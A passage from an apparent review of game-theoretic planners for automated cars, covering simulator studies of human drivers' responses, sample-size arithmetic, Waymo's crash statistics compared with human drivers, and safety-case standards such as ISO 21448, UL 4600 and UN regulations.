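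Scarì and colleagues acknowledge that asking about colours may have prompted people to report differences. They also excluded drives with collisions from the analysis of gaze and perceived safety, because they wanted to study typical encounters. Since 11 of the 14 collisions involved the planner, excluding them probably made the automated car's results for perceived safety look better.

The experiment had no predict-then-plan car for comparison, so it can't show whether the planner's game, its re-tuned weights or something else made the car's behaviour hard to interpret. One participant said that an automated car "did not seem to accelerate smoothly", which could be a tuning problem. The experiment did examine people's reactions in more depth than most. In one of the most thorough earlier studies that Scarì and colleagues found, 24 drivers met a planner at intersections and rated its safety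 and comfort, but each driver met it only three times.

### How many merges a comparison needs

A difference that isn't significant may still be real. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two collision rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials in each condition. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For rates of 1% and 3%,

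n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004,

which is about 760. With 200 trials per condition, an experiment would miss a real tripling of the collision rate about seven times in ten.

Repeated trials by the same person aren't independent, because a careful driver may avoid every collision while a careless one has several. If the outcomes of one person's trials have a correlation of ρ, m trials provide as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, ten merges by one person count as about 5.3. The 200 merges by 20 people then count as about 105, and reaching the equivalent of 760 independent merges would take about 145 people with ten merges each. Having the same people drive in both conditions helps, because this largely cancels out general differences in carefulness, though not differences in how people react to the automated car.

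Comparing collision rates takes far more trials when collisions are rarer. Distinguishing a rate of one collision per 100,000 merges from a rate of two per 100,000 would take about 2.4 million merges in each condition. Experiments with people can therefore reveal that a planner crashes often, but they can't show which of two planners is safer if both crash rarely. Gaze and perceived safety vary in every trial, so studying them takes fewer participants, but they are evidence of safety only if there is a separate reason to think they predict crashes.

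### Three automated drivers at an intersection

An experiment can also measure how people's responses depend on what the automated car does, which is the information a planner's driver model needs. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed data from 50 New York drivers at a virtual intersection with yield signs. They met a car that always yielded, one that never yielded, and one that decided with a neural network trained on encounters between people. Each car matched the participant's speed on the approach so that both would arrive at about the same time. Adding up the trials in all seven scenarios gives these results:

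| Automated car | Human went first | Automated car went first |
|---|---|---|
| **Never yields** | 10 (5%) | 185 (95%) |
| **Neural network** | 116 (58%) | 84 (42%) |
| **Always yields** | 151 (76%) | 48 (24%) |

Even the car that always yielded went first in about a quarter of the trials, presumably because the human waited too. A planner that predicts people will always go first when the car yields would often be wrong.

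Broaddus and colleagues then fitted a *response map*, a formula for how hard the driver accelerates or brakes:

u_H(t) = w_H · (human's recent positions) + w_A · (automated car's recent positions) + b.

The recent positions cover three seconds and end half a second before time t, to allow for reaction time. The weights w_H and w_A and the constant b are fitted to the data. Unlike a best response, the formula doesn't assume that the driver maximises a payoff. In one scenario, the fitted drivers braked when the yielding car or the neural-network car was close, but accelerated behind the car that never yielded, because that car cleared the intersection quickly.

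The formulas may not predict the driver's input very well. Broaddus and colleagues report that every formula had a mean squared error below 1, out of a possible 4. But the input ranged from −1 to 1, so a formula that always predicted zero would also have an error of at most 1.

They also fitted separate formulas according to who went first, which complicates the comparison between cars. The car that always yielded went first only in the quarter of its trials in which the human held back, while the car that never yielded went first in nearly all of its trials. Some of the difference between the formulas may therefore come from comparing hesitant drivers with everyone else.

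### Varying the car's selfishness

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, varied the payoffs instead. In their simulation, two cars start in neighbouring lanes and each has to move into the other's lane before the road ends. The planner searches for the pair of plans that maximises

α × automated car's payoff + (1 − α) × human's payoff.

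The automated car begins its half of the best pair, expecting the human to follow the other half, and plans again every 0.2 seconds. The selfishness factor α runs from 0, where only the human's payoff counts, to 1, where only the automated car's does. Bansal and colleagues recruited 21 people and kept the 19 with driving licences, who controlled their car with a keyboard while looking down on the road. Across 325 trials, the cars failed to reach their target lanes at these rates:

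| Selfishness (α) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human failed** | 15.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| **Automated car failed** | 52.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

Both cars failed least often at 0.6, and people changed lanes significantly faster at 0.6 than at 1. The difference in failures is less reliable because there were few failures. The percentages are consistent with one failure by the automated car and two by humans in 47 trials at 0.6, and four by the automated car and five by humans in 60 trials at 1.

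The fully unselfish car did worst because its objective didn't reward reaching its own lane. It switched between plans that were equally good for the human, and people rated it the least considerate. Geary and Gouk found in their lane-change game that too much altruism makes both cars yield, but in this experiment problems arose with only one altruistic car.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that a balanced payoff helps both drivers, but α changes the planner's predictions as well as its goals. At α = 1, the planner predicts that the human will choose whatever suits the automated car, and Bansal and colleagues suggest this is why the selfish car did badly. A selfish car with an accurate driver model might have reached its lane just as often. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to vary the car's payoff while keeping the driver model the same.

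The failure rates measure missed lane changes, so they are weak evidence about safety. Participants also rated whether the other car drove safely, but their answers showed no clear trend. Bansal and colleagues think the view from above made people feel too detached to judge.

### Drivers who learn what the car will do

On real roads, people would repeatedly meet the same planning software, in any car from the same fleet, and could learn to take advantage of a cautious planner. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game in which a person and an automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents in each, minus one cent for every two seconds they took.

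In the control group, the automated car backed off whenever the human took the bridge. Sixteen of the 18 participants took it out of turn at least once, and all 16 did so again. With another 37 participants, the automated car responded by blocking the bridge for 18 seconds in the next round. Cooper and colleagues call this a *Stackelberg punishment*. The car picks the plan with the highest payoff for itself among those that keep the human's payoff below a limit, in this case two cents. In this group, 31 participants took the bridge out of turn, and 14 of them never did it again. The difference from the control group was significant (p = 0.0016).

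The punishing car also sounded its horn, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of blocking. On a real road, the car would have to recognise the same driver when they next met, and blocking that driver would also delay everyone behind.

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people also learn to deal with an assertive planner. The automated car played the pure-follower Stackelberg game and was rewarded for slowing the human down without a collision. Each participant encountered it 36 times, split equally among a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and choosing whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants earned points for making progress and avoiding collisions.

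Online participants passed the automated car significantly more often in their last encounters than in their first (p < 0.001), except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. The ten drivers got significantly further along the road in their last encounters in all three settings. Sagheb and colleagues conclude that people learned to ignore or avoid a car designed to influence them.

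The drivers had practised without other cars until they reached expert scores, so that any later improvement wouldn't come from learning to use the simulator. But the study had no automated car that behaved neutrally, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to driving near any other car. The participants also had a strong incentive to get around a car designed only to slow them down. A driver who loses one second by letting someone merge has less reason to learn how to prevent it.

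### Keeping drivers uncertain

Sagheb and colleagues propose making the automated car harder to anticipate. In the version that did best with simulated drivers, the planner maximises

usual payoff + λ × H(b),

where b is the human's belief about whether the car wants to avoid a collision. H is the entropy of that belief, which is highest when the person is most uncertain, and λ sets its weight.

The test of this version on people used drones instead of cars. Eleven people crossed a room 25 times with each of two drones, which flew across their path. One drone was unpredictable, sometimes giving way early and sometimes only at close range. The other used the ordinary Stackelberg planner. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing up, so people yielded to it more. The ordinary drone's influence on people declined over the 25 crossings, but the decline was not statistically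 significant (p = 0.09).

The merge game shows why this remedy is troubling in a car. A driver who is sure the automated car will brake gets 2 from keeping speed and 1 from yielding. If the driver thinks the car will fail to brake with probability q, keeping speed is worth 2(1 − q) − 10q, which is less than 1 only if q is above 1/12, or about 8%. The car therefore keeps its influence over this driver only if the driver believes there is a real chance of a crash. Drivers can learn from experience if the car always brakes in the end, but there will be crashes if it sometimes doesn't.

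*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) adds human learning to the driver model. The planner estimates how a person currently responds to the car and how the car's behaviour will change that response in later encounters. For example, it might predict that a driver will become more aggressive after the car has cut in several times. It then chooses actions based on their predicted effect over many encounters.

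In a simulator, 20 people each completed 180 drives, 30 on a highway and 30 at an intersection with each of three planners. One planner used the ordinary Stackelberg game, the second added random noise to its actions, and the third used the new model. The new planner impeded the human drivers significantly more than the other two in both settings. At the intersection it also had significantly fewer collisions than either, but on the highway it had about as many as the planner with added noise. The significance tests appear to treat the 600 drives with each planner in each setting as independent observations, but only 20 people produced them, so the results are less certain than the very small p-values suggest.

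Participants found the new planner harder to predict and felt they had to change their driving more. Sagheb and colleagues take this as a sign that the planner succeeded, whereas Scarì and colleagues suggest that unpredictable driving may have made people feel less safe. The two views conflict because the planners had different goals. A car that tries to slow people down benefits from being unpredictable, but in an ordinary merge both drivers benefit from knowing who will go first. Sagheb and colleagues also warn that cars that repeatedly merge in front of people may make those people drive more aggressively, which could affect everyone else on the road.

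### What simulators leave out

Collision rates from simulators don't apply directly to roads, because nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash. In the experiment by Scarì and colleagues, at least 1% of merges ended in a collision even when both drivers were human. At that rate, someone who merged twice a day would crash about every seven weeks. The ratio of collision rates between two conditions might still apply to roads if the lack of danger affects both conditions equally, but that is far from certain. For example, the participants who sped up to get ahead of an erratic automated car might not have done so if a mistake could have injured them.

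Points and money partly replace the danger of real driving, but then the researchers decide how much a crash matters. In the bridge game, people lost money for every second of delay, which encouraged them to take the bridge out of turn. Drivers who are late for work might do the same, but the experiment doesn't measure how many real drivers would.

A headset and a desktop steering wheel don't reproduce the forces drivers feel when they brake or swerve. The simulator used by Scarì and colleagues had no mirrors, so people had to turn their heads to check for the other car. Wearing the headset also tired them. Both are particular problems for a study that measures effort by where people look. Small network delays also shifted the cars' positions slightly at the moment the drivers took over.

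Most of the participants were young:

| Study | Participants | Age | View and controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarì and colleagues** | 20 | Mean 25.7 | Headset, wheel and pedals |
| **Broaddus and colleagues** | 50 | Mean 27.5 | Headset, wheel and pedals |
| **Sagheb and colleagues, 2022** | 10 in person | Mean 24.7 | Wheel and pedals |
| **Sagheb and colleagues, 2025** | 20 | Mean 23.8 | Wheel and pedals |
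| **Bansal and colleagues** | 21 | All but one aged 21–40 | View from above, keyboard |
| **Cooper and colleagues** | 55 | Not recorded | Online game, arrow keys |

Many were also students or researchers at the university that ran the experiment. In the study by Scarì and colleagues, most already knew about automated vehicles and the algorithms that control them. Older drivers, who may react more slowly, and people who drive for a living are almost absent. *TGLD* (2025) used an aggression scale to recruit 18 aggressive and 18 defensive drivers, who drove in a 360-degree simulator with a game-theoretic lane-changing planner. Equal numbers make the two groups easier to compare, but the average over all 36 drivers doesn't represent ordinary traffic.

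### Physical cars and the ethics of testing

Experiments with real cars have mostly examined simpler behaviour than negotiating a merge. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) summarises several. In one, people followed an automated car differently from a human-driven one only when they could recognise it as automated. In another, 18 participants accepted smaller gaps around automated cars than around human-driven ones. A simulator experiment that disguises the automated car therefore measures how people respond to the way it moves, but not how their beliefs about automated cars affect their driving.

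Naidja and colleagues' two left-turn scenarios with a Renault Zoé are the closest thing to a track test of a game-theoretic planner. Leung and colleagues tested a real car against a virtual one controlled by a human, which includes the real car's tyres, brakes and steering delays without putting a second driver at risk. However, the person controlling the virtual car is in no more danger than someone in a simulator.

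Tests of assertive planners also raise a problem of consent. Scarì and colleagues told participants that they would meet only other participants, and Bansal and colleagues didn't mention that software was driving the other car. Both wanted to avoid biasing people's reactions. Scarì and colleagues obtained informed consent and ethics committee approval, but people can't fully consent to an encounter with an automated car if they don't know it's automated. In a simulator, the likely harm is limited to discomfort and tiredness, and researchers can explain the deception afterwards. Scarì and colleagues suggest that future studies tell one group about the automated car and compare that group with one that doesn't know.

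With physical cars, the same deception would put people at risk of injury. Telling drivers exactly when a car will cut in would stop them reacting naturally, but they can't accept the risk without knowing something about the test. Researchers could ask volunteers to agree in advance to unannounced manoeuvres on a closed track, start at low speed, and use a safety filter to limit how close the automated car may come. Each precaution makes the test less like the encounters that matter most for safety, and the volunteers would probably be more alert than usual. Drivers on a public road would react naturally, but they haven't agreed to take part.

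## Public-road records and the safety case

Robotaxis (driverless taxis hailed by app) already share public roads with drivers who react naturally and can get hurt. Nobody randomises what the cars do, so most of the evidence is crash reports and mileage. Waymo's record is the most useful because, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other US operators don't publish their driverless mileage.

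### Crash rates compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human rates come from police reports and mileage on surface streets in the same areas, with more weight on the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault:

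| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any injury** | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| **Airbag deployed in any vehicle** | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| **Serious injury or death** | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals assume that Waymo's crash count is Poisson and that the human rate is known exactly, so they reflect random variation in Waymo's count but not errors in the human benchmark.

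The benchmark for injuries includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, the expected number would be about 696 and the reduction 74%. The reductions against the other two benchmarks, which have no such correction, are at least as large, so under-reporting can't explain the result.

The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many who drive older cars. Waymo can't compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The age of the cars seems to matter less. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study insurance claims over 25 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower for Waymo's cars than for all human-driven vehicles, and 90% lower than for recent models.

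The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. It therefore provides little evidence about highway merging, which many of the planners in earlier sections were designed to handle.

Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of this comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo summarises the paper's findings as 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving cyclists and motorcyclists. The latest figures are almost the same, at 96% for intersections, 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

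The most important independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met this standard, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The interval around that reduction is about 60% to 76%, accounting only for chance.

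IIHS puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. Rates for all reportable crashes varied more between cities. They were 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and, in a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction. The two San Francisco figures needn't conflict, because they measure different outcomes, but they differ enough that a single percentage for "safer than humans" can be misleading.

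### The crashes that remain

Waymo's injury crashes have fallen much more in some categories than in others:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vehicles at an intersection** | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| **Vehicles side by side** | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| **Front of one vehicle into rear of another** | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| **Single vehicle** | 72 | 2 | 97% |

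Rear-end crashes make up 17% of the expected injury crashes but 48% of Waymo's, although the rate of these crashes per mile has halved. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares driverless cars with human drivers using such shares, which don't require mileage data, so it can include every operator that files federal reports. This method can't show whether an operator's cars crash more or less often than people do.

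Teoh and colleagues separated rear-end crashes by which car hit the other. Waymo's rate of hitting the vehicle ahead was 91% lower than the human rate, and its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower. Every rear-end crash has one car in front and one behind, so human drivers as a group are in each position about equally often. These reductions therefore imply that the Waymo car is in front in about 87% of its rear-end crashes.

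Waymo's cars are hit from behind less often than human drivers are, although Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would allow them to be hit more often. Abrupt braking may still have contributed to some of these rear-end crashes. To find out, researchers would need to know how hard each car was braking before the crash and how often Waymo's cars brake that hard without being hit.

The comparison could also miss some crashes caused by a planner that forces its way into gaps. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, because police data don't list vehicles that weren't hit. If a robotaxi cuts in and the driver behind swerves into a barrier, that crash isn't counted for the robotaxi. The human data also wouldn't count it for a person who did the same thing.

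### How people cut in front of a robotaxi

Crashes are too rare to show how drivers ordinarily behave around automated cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from Waymo's cars to compare 706 cut-ins by drivers ahead of the Waymo with 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles.

| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
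|---|---|---|
| **Median gap** (95% interval) | 7.58 m (7.43–7.80) | 9.57 m (9.14–9.99) |
| **Gaps under 10 m** | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| **Gaps under 5 m** | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| **Median speed of the car cutting in** | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Alhuraish and colleagues still found a difference in gaps when they compared only events at similar speeds (7.51 metres against 9.25). This agrees with the field experiment in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps around automated cars. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to give way, or may have correctly judged that it brakes reliably, so that a smaller gap carries no more risk. The recordings can't show which explanation is correct or whether drivers knew the car was automated.

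A smaller gap isn't necessarily more dangerous either, because a car that has moved in front of the Waymo and is travelling faster is pulling away from it. Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the higher speed of the cars cutting in as a sign that drivers close in on the Waymo faster, but in 91% of these events the gap was not closing at the moment of entry. The smallest gaps were also less common ahead of a Waymo than ahead of a human driver.

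Some of the measurements are also hard to believe. The smallest distance during a lane change can't exceed the distance at entry, yet the median smallest distance, 12.1 metres, is larger than the median gap at entry. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, barely above the detection software's 0.5-second minimum, so some events may not be complete lane changes. Waymo first released this dataset in 2021, before most people had driven near a robotaxi.

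If the difference is real, a planner whose driver model comes from human traffic will predict larger gaps than it gets. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend an extra buffer of at least two metres. That would give the car more time to respond, but the longer gap could lead more drivers to cut in. Simulator experiments have shown that people change their behaviour as they become familiar with a car, so an operator would need to measure gaps again after adding the buffer.

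### Hard braking and stand-offs

Robotaxis can also injure people without hitting anything. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) describes federal workplace records that the news site TechCrunch obtained. The records list at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025 from sudden braking and swerving. One Waymo test driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path.

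Test drivers for Amazon-owned Zoox said their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, often because the software had detected something that wasn't there. A better model of other drivers wouldn't prevent these false detections. Calculating an injury rate would also require the number of miles driven, and test cars may run software that passengers never encounter. But the injuries show why an evaluation should count hard braking separately from crashes.

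Robotaxis from different companies now also meet one another. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) reports that pedestrians filmed a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla in a three-way stand-off. This resembles the wait/yield outcome in the merge game, and the scale-model cars that both stopped when each took the follower's role. The video doesn't show what the planners were computing, so a perception problem or a fixed rule could also have caused the stand-off. Companies could prevent some stand-offs by agreeing on a rule for who goes first, which they can't do with human drivers.

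### Assertive driving and undisclosed planners

An operator can reduce stand-offs and needless waiting by making its cars more assertive. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that Waymo had deliberately done this. Waymo's published totals show no clear increase in crash rates since then. Through December 2025, its cars had 122 injury crashes in 170.7 million miles, or 0.71 per million miles. Over the next six months, the totals rose by 61 injury crashes and 100.6 million miles, or 0.61 per million. The rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed rose from 0.28 to 0.32 per million miles, a difference that chance could easily explain.

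This comparison is rough because the later total adds Atlanta and Waymo doesn't break its results down by software release. The cars may have become more assertive well before the end of 2025, and other software changes could have offset any added risk.

Operators disclose much less about their planners than about their crashes. Waymo has described its software in general terms as a large neural network that predicts other road users' movements and proposes paths, with a separate component that checks them. In 2022, Tesla presented a planner that searched through combinations of which cars, including its own, would go first or give way, but the company later moved to a neural network that handles most of the driving. Mobileye has published the equations of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which limit what a planner may do without specifying how it chooses. None of these descriptions shows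 that a current fleet solves the kind of game that Fisac and colleagues or the equilibrium solvers use.

Fleet crash rates therefore cannot be credited to game-theoretic planning unless an operator documents that its cars used it. Even then, the planner would be only one possible cause. A robotaxi has no human driver who might be drunk, looking at a phone or speeding on purpose, and its sensors cover every direction. Waymo's cars can also get help from remote workers. The 97% reduction in single-vehicle crashes can't owe much to game-theoretic planning, since no other driver was directly involved. To measure the effect of game-theoretic planning, an operator would have to run the same cars on the same streets with and without it.

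### How many miles without a death

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and they are the hardest to measure. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). For a fleet without a fatal crash to be 95% confident of beating the rate r, this probability has to be at most 5%:

e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2024, which gives 250 million miles. Partial figures for 2025 were closer to 1.1, which would raise the requirement to about 272 million. (The 275 million miles that Li and colleagues cited comes from the same formula with an older rate of 1.09.) Each fatal crash increases the distance:

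| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to beat 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| **0** | 250 million |
| **1** | 395 million |
| **2** | 525 million |
| **3** | 646 million |

Waymo has passed the first of these distances, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The stopped Waymo can hardly be blamed, but the human rate also includes people who were hit while stopped. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference.

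The national rate isn't quite the right benchmark, either, because it counts deaths, whereas a fleet's record counts how many of its vehicles were in a fatal crash. Counting vehicles can give a much higher rate. Waymo reports that in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes of all kinds per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If a fatal crash typically involves 1.5 vehicles and kills 1.1 people, 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles correspond to about 1.6 vehicles in fatal crashes, and the distance a fleet must drive without a fatal crash falls to about 183 million miles. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, which differ from the city streets in Waymo's comparison.

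Even a fleet whose true rate was 80% below the human one would have only a 55% chance of passing this test by driving 250 million miles without a fatal crash. If it had a fatal crash, it would have to drive more miles to demonstrate its safety.

### What a software update does to the count

The formula assumes that the rate stays the same for all n miles. A new planner may have a different rate, so strictly speaking the mile count restarts with each update. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 92 million miles in the four cities other than Atlanta, or roughly 15 million a month. At that pace, driving 250 million miles would take more than 16 months.

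Suppose a release stays in use for six weeks and covers 23 million miles without a death. That rules out only death rates above 13 per 100 million miles, or 11 times the national figure. Injury crashes are much more informative. Over the same distance, human drivers would have about 87 at Waymo's benchmark rate, and Waymo would have about 15 at its usual rate. Injury crash counts would show within weeks if a release was no safer than human drivers, but not if it was 20% worse than the previous release.

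Waymo pools data from all its software releases to get more precise results, as researchers do when they study other safety technologies. The pooled results show whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but they can hide a recent problem. If a fleet had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over its first 250 million miles, and a new release had 2.0 per million over the next 21 million, the pooled rate would rise only to 0.71.

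Engineers don't need to discard all the miles recorded before a software update if the update changed only the voice that greets passengers. For a larger change, they need a specific argument that the old evidence still applies. That argument is hardest to make for a change in how assertively the car drives, because it alters how other drivers respond as well as what the car does.

### A safety case for an interactive planner

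A fleet's record can only be collected after the cars are on the road, so a developer needs a *safety case* to justify putting them there. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo uses one to decide whether a release poses an unreasonable risk, and says that its crash statistics later serve as a check on that process. It uses those statistics to support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers, but relies on the safety case for the separate claim that they are safe enough.

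A fleet can have few injuries and still have a dangerous fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin. No child had been hit, so the fault would not have shown up in injury statistics.

The argument for a planner that merges by predicting other drivers' responses might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption about other drivers | Monitoring after release |
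|---|---|---|---|
| **The planner predicts well enough who will yield** | Recorded traffic, then merges with randomised timing | They respond to this car as the people in the tests did | Predicted and actual yielding, by city and release |
| **A wrong prediction rarely leads to a crash** | Closed-loop tests with uncooperative drivers, and a safety filter | Their braking, acceleration and steering stay within stated limits | How often drivers exceed the limits |
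| **Others don't have to make emergency manoeuvres** | Simulator and track tests | They can see the car and react in time | Hard braking and swerving nearby, with or without contact |
| **The evidence still applies after months of use** | Comparisons between releases | They haven't learned to exploit the car | Changes in cut-in gaps and refusals to yield |

The second claim shows how monitoring can make up for the scarcity of crashes. Suppose a fleet makes a million merges a month, and other drivers exceed the assumed limits in one merge out of 10,000. That gives about 100 such encounters a month, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 20%. If the car avoids a collision in 99% of them, the fleet has about one collision a month. By the 3/r rule, showing that the car fails in less than 1% of them takes about 300 encounters without a collision, or three months of driving.

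Engineers can't wait three months before the first release, so the initial figure must come from simulation and track tests. If people then exceed the limits twice as often as expected, the expected number of collisions doubles, and the operator can respond before many collisions happen. It could widen the limits, make the car wait more often, or stop it from merging in dense traffic.

A safety case can also have flaws that its own evidence doesn't reveal. The developer chooses the claims and the acceptable level of risk, and may overlook a behaviour that turns out to be common. Independent reviewers can look for missing hazards, but they need access to the driver model and its errors, which operators rarely publish.

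### What standards ask about other drivers

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a planner may wrongly predict that a driver will yield while its software and sensors are working as designed. The standard requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, including the behaviour of other road users, and to reduce the risk from both known and undiscovered scenarios. They must also keep watching for new hazards once the system is in use.

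UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It doesn't prescribe a planning method or a maximum crash rate. Developers have to consider how people will interact with the vehicle, including people who break traffic rules. They also have to define measurable indicators that would show when an assumption in the safety case no longer holds. For an interactive planner, a natural indicator would be how often drivers fail to yield when the planner predicted they would.

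A third standard, IEEE 2846, is more specific about what counts as foreseeable. It lists the quantities a safety model needs assumptions about, such as how hard another driver may brake and how long they take to respond, but leaves the values to developers and regulators.

Some United Nations regulations do supply numbers. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in, provided that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is more than

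v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the difference in speed. This corresponds to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². If the other vehicle is 5 m/s slower, the threshold is about 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 metres. At smaller gaps, the rule doesn't require the car to prevent the collision.

That rule covers what other drivers do to the automated car. Regulation No. 79, on steering, also limits how lane changes by driver-assistance systems may affect other drivers. It treats a lane change as critical if an approaching driver would have to brake harder than 3 m/s², allowing 0.4 seconds for the driver to respond. Like the braking limit in Burger and colleagues' planner, this limit assumes that the driver responds promptly.

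The UN has also drafted a general regulation on automated driving systems, which was due for a vote in June 2026. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reports on how the vehicles perform in service, rather than on a formula for each manoeuvre.

The United States has traditionally required much less before release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that mostly concern equipment, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. Its crash-reporting order requires operators to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS warns that this system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. States add their own rules. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

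Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also provides for monitoring and investigation once vehicles are in use, and the government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. A careful and competent driver expects some people to misjudge a gap or refuse to yield, so a manufacturer could hardly defend a merge that was safe only if the other driver cooperated.
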